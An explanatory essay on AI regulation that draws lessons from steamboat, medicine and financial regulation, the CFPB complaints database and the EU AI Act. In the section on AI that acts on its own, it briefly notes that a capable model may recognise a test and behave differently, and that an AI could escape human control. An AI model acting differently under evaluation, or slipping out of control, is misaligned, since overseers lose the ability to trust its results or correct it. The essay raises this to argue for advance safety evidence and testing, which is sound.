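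| Who collected information? | Government recorded accidents and published findings | Professional bodies at first, then government |
| Who tested? | Government investigated accidents | The law demanded increasingly strict tests before granting a licence |
| Which tools? | Licences for pilots, registration and certification of aircraft, compulsory insurance, legal liability | Licences to make and sell medicines, labelling rules, limits on advertising, criminal penalties |

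The table shows that aviation and medicines both ended up with licensing but reached it differently. Aviation regulators learned largely from crashes, while medicines regulators came to demand evidence before a product went on sale. In medicines, professional bodies first did work that the government later took over. The volunteers on hospital AI committees may be at a similar early stage.

Opponents of steamboat regulation in Britain said that accidents were isolated incidents, and that an owner might stop taking care if he thought an official body had taken responsibility. People still make the first argument about modern disasters such as Chernobyl and Bhopal. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers should learn from such disasters, calls it a common misconception. The second argument is more serious, because an inspection certificate can give an owner an excuse, so a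 regulator has to keep the owner liable as well.

Ganesh concludes from the comparison that no government got its rules right the first time, but that early efforts gave later ones something to build on. She also finds that governments repeatedly gathered information when experts disagreed.

She does not present the five cases as exhaustive. She is generally cautious about precedent, and adds that it may make regulators less creative and that the harms they overlook may fall particularly on marginalised communities. She also identifies problems that the older cases barely raise. For example, AI makes individualised decisions, so unlike passengers on an exploding steamboat, a person it harms may never discover that others suffered for the same reason.

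### What the cases leave out

All five technologies were eventually regulated, so they are useful for studying how regulation develops. But they cannot show how often governments fail to act at all, or how often a first law does more harm than good. A fairer test would include cases that ended badly.

Lindsey gives an example from Britain. The Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone carrying a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle, and limited these vehicles to four miles an hour on open roads and two in towns. Parliament had in mind steam engines weighing up to 14 tons, but the same rules applied to the one-ton motor cars of the 1890s. Parliament did not repeal the flag requirement until 1896. Critics have long blamed the Act for Britain's loss of its lead in the car industry, though Lindsey does not try to prove them right. Parliament did eventually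 correct its mistake, which is consistent with Ganesh's argument, but it took 31 years to do so.

Lindsey also lists the three Steamboat Acts among regulatory efforts that failed to prevent harm. He considers much the same history as Ganesh and her co-authors, but he tends to judge each Act by the disasters that followed it, while they judge the whole sequence by where it led. His approach is misleading when traffic is growing quickly, because even a much safer industry will still have terrible accidents. But Ganesh's approach can make almost any bad law look like a useful first step. The fairest measure is probably what each law changed compared with what would have happened without it, which Langlois and colleagues tried to estimate.

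The two sides are closer on policy than this suggests. Lindsey also favours regulation that governments revise regularly, with an expert central body controlling both how companies build a technology and how people use it. But his examples show that regulation can be too vague, like the 1838 Act, or too specific, like the Locomotive Act, a difficulty that the phrase "trial and error" obscures.

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, risked the second mistake. It would have covered only AI models whose training cost over $100 million and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that needed about 3 per cent of that computation and outscored recent leading models. An agency that can update technical rules without a new statute is more likely to avoid both mistakes.

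Others object to regulating early. The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) calls it a fallacy to think that early rules can anticipate the problems of a complex technology, because this assumes people at the time knew what we know now. The objection has some force against laws that depend on foresight, but less against Ganesh, who expects early laws to be wrong in places. She then has to accept, however, that people will suffer some harm before the government learns from it.

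### AI that acts on its own

The extent of that harm depends on what AI can do. In a March 2023 policy report, Ganesh judged that human-level AI was unlikely within three to five years and might be unachievable even in the longer term. She also argued that exaggerated claims about language models were drawing disproportionate attention to the risks of superintelligent machines.

Her forecast runs to March 2028, so it could still prove right, especially as people disagree about what counts as human-level AI. But it looks much weaker in December 2026 than when she made it, and her doubt that human-level AI is possible at all has held up least well. AI agents now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies.

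Her complaint about attention has held up better. AI can contribute to wrongful arrests and biased hiring without being superintelligent, and the victims still need a remedy. She wanted regulators to concentrate on current, practical uses of AI, but these now include systems that act with little supervision, so paying attention to autonomous AI no longer has to mean neglecting the present.

The steamboat analogy is weaker for such systems. A boiler behaves the same whether or not an inspector is watching, but a capable AI model may recognise a test and behave differently. RAND, an American research organisation, found no perfect historical model for governing AI and noted that physical and non-physical assets pose different challenges. An inspector can stop a steamboat from leaving the dock, but software is much harder to recall once its developer has released it.

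Inspection also came at a natural point, before a boat took on passengers. But a company can use an AI model in its own research for months without selling it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes that developers document their safety practices throughout development and disclose them to an independent auditor. Like the steamboat system, this would use an independent inspector, but inspection would begin earlier.

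Time is a greater difficulty. Fourteen years passed between the first Steamboat Act and the second, and another 19 before the third. Boilers changed gradually, so a rule from 1852 still made sense in 1860. If AI speeds up AI research, the technology could change several times while a legislature debates a single revision.

Trial and error also works only if a society can recover from its errors. The *Sultana* disaster killed a huge number of people, but Congress could still respond. A sufficiently powerful AI system outside human control might leave no one able to do so. Regulators therefore have reason to demand evidence of safety in advance, as they do with medicines. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a similar proposal, borrowed from nuclear regulation, under which developers must show that they keep certain risks below a set threshold.

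The analogy is still useful here because the Franklin Institute studied explosions without waiting for another wreck. Its team burst boilers on purpose where nobody would get hurt, and finished two years before Congress passed the first Act. Regulators can similarly study dangerous AI behaviour through deliberate tests under controlled conditions. They would have to share the results faster, though, since the Institute's findings took 13 years to reach a wide readership.

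## Lessons from financial regulation and her proposals for AI rules

Ganesh studied consumer finance before she turned to AI, but she lists no separate paper on financial regulation among her publications. She draws lessons from finance in the 2024 policy report and, more briefly, in the 2023 chapter with Vallor. The report's cut-off was March 2023. Since then, the American complaints database she presented as a model has lost part of its public record, and the EU's draft AI Act, which she criticised, has become law.

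### What Britain changed after 2008

The financial crisis of 2008 is a clear example of the problem of many hands. American lenders gave mortgages to people who were unlikely to repay them and sold the loans to banks. The banks bundled the loans into securities, rating agencies gave many of these their highest grade, and insurers took on some of the risk. Ganesh blames the complexity of the products, the failure of risk-prediction models throughout the system, and bad practices at banks, insurers and rating agencies. Finance is a closer precedent for AI than steamboats are, because firms relied on statistical predictions that turned out to be wrong.

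At the time, Britain had a single financial regulator, the Financial Services Authority. The Financial Services Act 2012 divided its work among three bodies. The Financial Policy Committee looks for dangers to the whole financial system, the Prudential Regulation Authority checks that individual banks and insurers are sound, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects consumers. The FCA can also ban a financial product, even if another regulator licensed the firm that sells it.

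Dividing the work helps because a supervisor who examines one bank may find nothing wrong, even though every other bank holds the same risky assets. AI could create a similar danger if many lenders bought their credit model from one supplier. An error in the model would lead them all to reject the same people, and no single lender would notice.

The banking industry argued that regulation was expensive, put Britain at a disadvantage and restricted lending. Opponents also warned that banks would leave London, and critics complained that having three regulators was too complex. This last complaint is the most relevant to AI, because the hospital staff Ganesh later interviewed were already struggling with competing guidance from too many bodies.

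Ganesh's summary omits the British reform most relevant to responsibility gaps. Since 2016, each senior manager at a bank has had a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The duty exists before anything goes wrong, and it falls on someone with real power over the process, so it is less likely to create a moral crumple zone.

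British regulators mostly apply existing duties like this one to AI. The Data Lab, a Scottish innovation centre, published a guest article describing the FCA's approach as based on principles such as fairness and accountability, unlike the EU's more rigid rules. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for waiting to see what happened. It asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year what it expects of senior managers when AI harms customers.

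### Insurers and auditors

An insurer can do some of a regulator's work by charging more to cover a dangerous machine, or by refusing to cover it. Governments with tight budgets have found this useful. But Ganesh warns of moral hazard, where insurance encourages the risk it covers, and cites the American housing boom. Mortgage insurance repaid part of a lender's loss when a borrower defaulted, so an insured lender had less reason to check whether the borrower could afford the loan.

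Mortgage insurers had an interest in checking loans for themselves, but Ganesh cites a study of moral hazard among them by the economists Neil Bhutta and Benjamin Keys. An insurer collects premiums now and pays most claims later, and its shareholders can lose only what they invested, so covering bad loans can look profitable until house prices fall.

A hospital with insurance against AI errors might likewise put less effort into monitoring its tools. Ganesh also mentions adverse selection, which happens when one side of a deal knows more about the risk than the other. The hospitals with the least reliable tools would be the most eager to buy insurance, and an insurer that couldn't tell them apart would have to charge everyone the same. Insurers can reduce both problems by requiring tests and making customers pay part of each loss. But they need records of past failures to set a fair price,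 which is a reason to establish adverse event reporting before relying on insurance.

Ganesh concludes from two cases that AI audits must be completely independent. The first is Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. Andersen also earned large consulting fees from Enron, so it risked losing a valuable client if its audits were strict. The second is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that the Federal Aviation Administration certified after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees.

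She describes both the Enron and Boeing scandals as regulatory capture, though the term fits Enron only loosely because its auditor, Andersen, was a private firm. This difference affects the remedy. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling consultancy to their audit clients, which removes much of the conflict of interest Andersen had. The FAA, however, depended on Boeing for expertise. AI regulators may find that kind of dependence harder to fix, since such a ban does not give a government its own experts.

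### Pooling complaints

Someone who gets an unfavourable decision from an AI system usually sees only their own result. Ganesh argues that this makes such decisions hard to contest, because a strong legal case or political campaign typically needs a group of claimants. She wants governments to make sure people know about the decision and its basis, and to let them report harm to a public body that pools and publishes the reports.

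One of her models is the complaints database of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an agency that Congress created after the 2008 crisis. The public database began with credit card complaints from June 2012, according to the CFPB's *Disclosure of Credit Card Complaint Data* (2012). From 2015, the CFPB also published customers' own accounts of what happened, if they agreed. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) explains that the Bureau typically sends a complaint to the company, which often replies within 15 days, and then adds the complaint to the database without the customer's personal information.

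An invented case shows how this could help. Ana earns a weekly wage and applies for a loan, but the lender's model turns her down. American law entitles her to the specific main reasons for the refusal. The lender must also name the agency that supplied any credit report it relied on, so that she can check the report for mistakes. The lender's letter says her income is unstable. Ana knows it isn't, but she cannot tell whether the model made an error or judged other applicants safer.

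Suppose that 200 rejected applicants complain about this lender, and 120 of them mention a weekly wage, although only a tenth of the lender's applicants have one. An official who notices this has a reason to demand the lender's records. They show that the model rejects half of weekly earners but only a fifth of monthly earners with similar incomes and credit histories. This happens because weekly earners have four paydays in most months and five in some, and the model treats the difference as instability.

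The complaints alone could not have established this, though they gave the official a place to look. They came only from people who bothered to write, and they do not show how many weekly earners got a loan.

### The complaints database since 2025

On 14 August 2026, the CFPB stopped publishing customers' written accounts of their complaints and the charts that went with the data. It still collects complaints and shares them with other agencies. Cobalt Intelligence's *CFPB Pulls 3M Complaint Narratives* lists fifteen fields per complaint that remain public, including the company, the issue and the state. In Ana's case, a journalist or researcher searching the database could still find the 200 complaints about one lender, but not the clue about weekly wages, which would be in the customers' own words.

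The Bureau stopped publishing consumers' accounts because it considers them one-sided, unrepresentative and impractical to verify, and believes publishing them needlessly harms companies' reputations. AFSA (2026), in *The CFPB Addresses Database Flaw*, argued on lenders' behalf that "A complaint is a claim, not a finding." Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Ends Publication of Consumer Complaint Narratives and Data Visualizations* (2026) adds that customers sometimes complained about the wrong company. The Consumer Federation of America, however, calls the complaint system an early warning for state attorneys general. A fair-lending lawyer quoted by the National Association of Consumer Advocates (2026) expects discrimination to become harder to prove.

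The companies are right that the number of complaints does not measure misconduct. But a pattern of complaints can be worth investigating even if some of the individual accounts are false, so the companies' objection is a better argument for adding a prominent warning than for removing the accounts.

The volume of complaints is a harder problem. The Bureau received over 6.5 million in 2025 and sent them to more than 4,000 companies, according to NCLC's *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database*. The Bureau partly blames its difficulties on abuse of the system, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026) explains, and has focused its reforms on complaints about credit reports. A similar system for AI would have to handle mass-produced complaints, which language models make very easy to write.

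The Bureau's own future is also uncertain. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its 1,700 employees, but a federal judge stopped it. In June 2026 an appeals court blocked a revised plan to cut about two-thirds of the staff immediately (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans*, 2026). The following month a judge approved an agreement between the Bureau and its union that pauses mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026). In September the nominee, Brian Johnson, cleared the Senate Banking Committee on a party-line vote (Williams, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*, 2026).

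Ganesh insisted that whichever body collects AI complaints must have adequate statutory authority. The Bureau's experience supports her view and suggests that the statute should be more specific. Congress required the Bureau to collect complaints but let it decide whether to publish the accounts, so it could end publication with a press release. A legislature that wants outsiders to look for patterns should require publication by law. Even then, the law would achieve little if the agency had almost no staff left to read the complaints.

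### Her proposals for AI

Ganesh would start with a single government body to record adverse events involving AI, in addition to the regulators for each sector. A hospital regulator and a financial regulator might each see one odd failure without realising that the same underlying model had caused both. She suggests copying voluntary projects such as the AI Incident Database, but these rely heavily on press coverage, so they are likely to miss cases like Ana's that never make the news. A government body could require companies to report adverse events.

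She also wants governments to consider more licensing of high-risk AI systems and the people who operate them. Many people are involved in the food industry too, but its producers, sellers and inspectors are licensed, whereas anyone can take a model from the internet and build it into a product. The principle is to hold each contributor accountable, so that nobody can pass a risk on to someone who can't reduce it.

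Ganesh mentions the Responsible AI License, which researchers had recently proposed, as one possible framework. But this is a software licence, which sets the conditions on which a developer lets others use a model, and it is mainly up to the developer to enforce them. To fit her argument, a licence would need to be closer to a bank's permission to trade, which a financial regulator can withdraw.

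Her proposals on public procurement are easier to carry out, since a government can set conditions on what it buys without first regulating the whole industry. Before buying an AI system, officials would assess its likely effects and ask whether it improves on what they already do. Ganesh cites Canada's official questionnaire for assessing algorithms as an example. She also wants a scientific basis for the purchase and a remedy ready for people the system harms. The government would also have to insist on access to the system, because intellectual property law can prevent a buyer from inspecting it.

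Ganesh compares exaggerated claims about AI to the false advertising that medicines laws restricted. She is especially critical of software marketed as detecting job applicants' emotions, which she calls pseudoscientific. Regulators may need to ban some uses, and they would need new powers and skilled staff to examine systems that companies keep secret. When she wrote, the US Federal Trade Commission had already promised to act against false claims about AI.

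Her last major proposal is a central authority that would take complaints from decision subjects and issue remedies. Besides the CFPB, she points to Britain's police super-complaints, which let designated organisations raise a problem on behalf of the public. Such complaints could be particularly valuable for AI, because a charity that advises many rejected borrowers may notice a pattern that no borrower could see alone.

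Ganesh does not estimate the cost of her proposals or rank them. Procurement rules and a reporting body seem sensible places to begin, since both would produce evidence about which systems need a licence.

### The EU AI Act

The draft EU AI Act sorted AI systems into four tiers: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. Ganesh considers the categories somewhat arbitrary. She argues that risk depends on how people enter, label and interpret data as well as on the type of system. For example, a radiologist who uses a tool to choose which scans to read first runs different risks from one who uses it to double-check scans after reading them. Fixed tiers also give companies a reason to avoid the heavily regulated categories, even when a system in one of them would be useful.

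She also objects that the draft set out duties for the "providers" and "users" of AI but neglected decision subjects. She adds that it treated human oversight as a way to reduce risk, which could create a moral crumple zone if the human lacked the knowledge or control to do the job.

The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, keeps the tiers but partly addresses the other objections. People subject to certain high-risk decisions, including most credit scoring, can ask for an explanation, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a national authority. Organisations must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, though those people may still lack the time or information to overrule the system.

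Ganesh's objection to tiers is harder to act on. She wants a robust process to assess risks and collect reports of harm for every system that uses data-driven techniques, which would include many harmless ones. She also recommends licensing for "high-risk applications", which requires a regulator to decide which applications are high-risk. Her criticism is a better argument for letting regulators revise the categories than for having none.

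The final Act also includes a form of adverse event reporting. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. These incidents include deaths, serious injuries and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But providers may not notice a pattern of unfair refusals, and their reports do not go into a public database like the one Ganesh admired.

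The rules for high-risk systems are also taking effect later than planned. AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR*, a radiology news report, describes a European Commission proposal to move the deadline for AI in products such as medical devices to 2028. By July 2026, Oxford Law Blogs (2026) was describing delays for high-risk systems, some until 2028. The reporting duty concerns high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until the classification applies.

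### Whether finance is a good model

Verdict reported that Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, also wanted leaders to use financial regulation as a blueprint for AI. But financial regulators start with advantages that an AI regulator may lack. They know which firms they supervise because banks need a licence, while an AI developer may not have one. They can also usually count losses in money, whereas it is difficult to put a figure on harms such as being denied a job interview.

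The objection is weaker when the organisation using AI already has a licence, as banks do. Open Banker points out that American rules on model risk management, under which banks test and keep checking their models, already cover AI that produces quantitative estimates. Banks therefore have an established practice for the monitoring that Ganesh found so neglected in hospitals. The objection is stronger for an employer using recruitment software, or for a developer that releases a model for anyone to adapt. In these cases, governments would first have to find out who is using which systems, which is why Ganesh's proposals for registration matter.

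The losses were also hard to measure in finance before 2008. Firms had precise figures for their risks, but many of those figures were wrong. AI regulators could make the same mistake if they trusted a developer's test scores too readily.

The legal scholar Jason Jia-Xi Wu objects that existing consumer finance rules do not meaningfully protect people from AI discrimination, because lawmakers and judges put too much faith in free markets and consumer choice. A list of reasons like the one in Ana's letter helps someone who can correct a mistake or choose another lender, but it does little for someone whom every lender's model rejects. Ganesh's plan to pool complaints partly answers this objection, since applicants would not have to fight alone, but it still depends on an agency that is willing to act on what it finds.

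The record of financial regulators before 2008 is the most uncomfortable objection. The OECD working paper summarised by Oxford Law Blogs argues that, with large technology companies, governments now face the same difficulties that financial regulators often failed to overcome in those years. Britain's Financial Services Authority could license and inspect banks but still failed to prevent the collapse of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender it supervised. Giving an AI regulator similar powers would not be enough.

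Ganesh can reply that Britain learned from the failure and changed its institutions, as her account of regulation by trial and error predicts. But the failure was extremely expensive, and it is hard to tell how well the new structure works. Britain has not had another banking crisis on that scale, but its banks must also hold much more capital than in 2008, which would have made them safer under a single regulator too.
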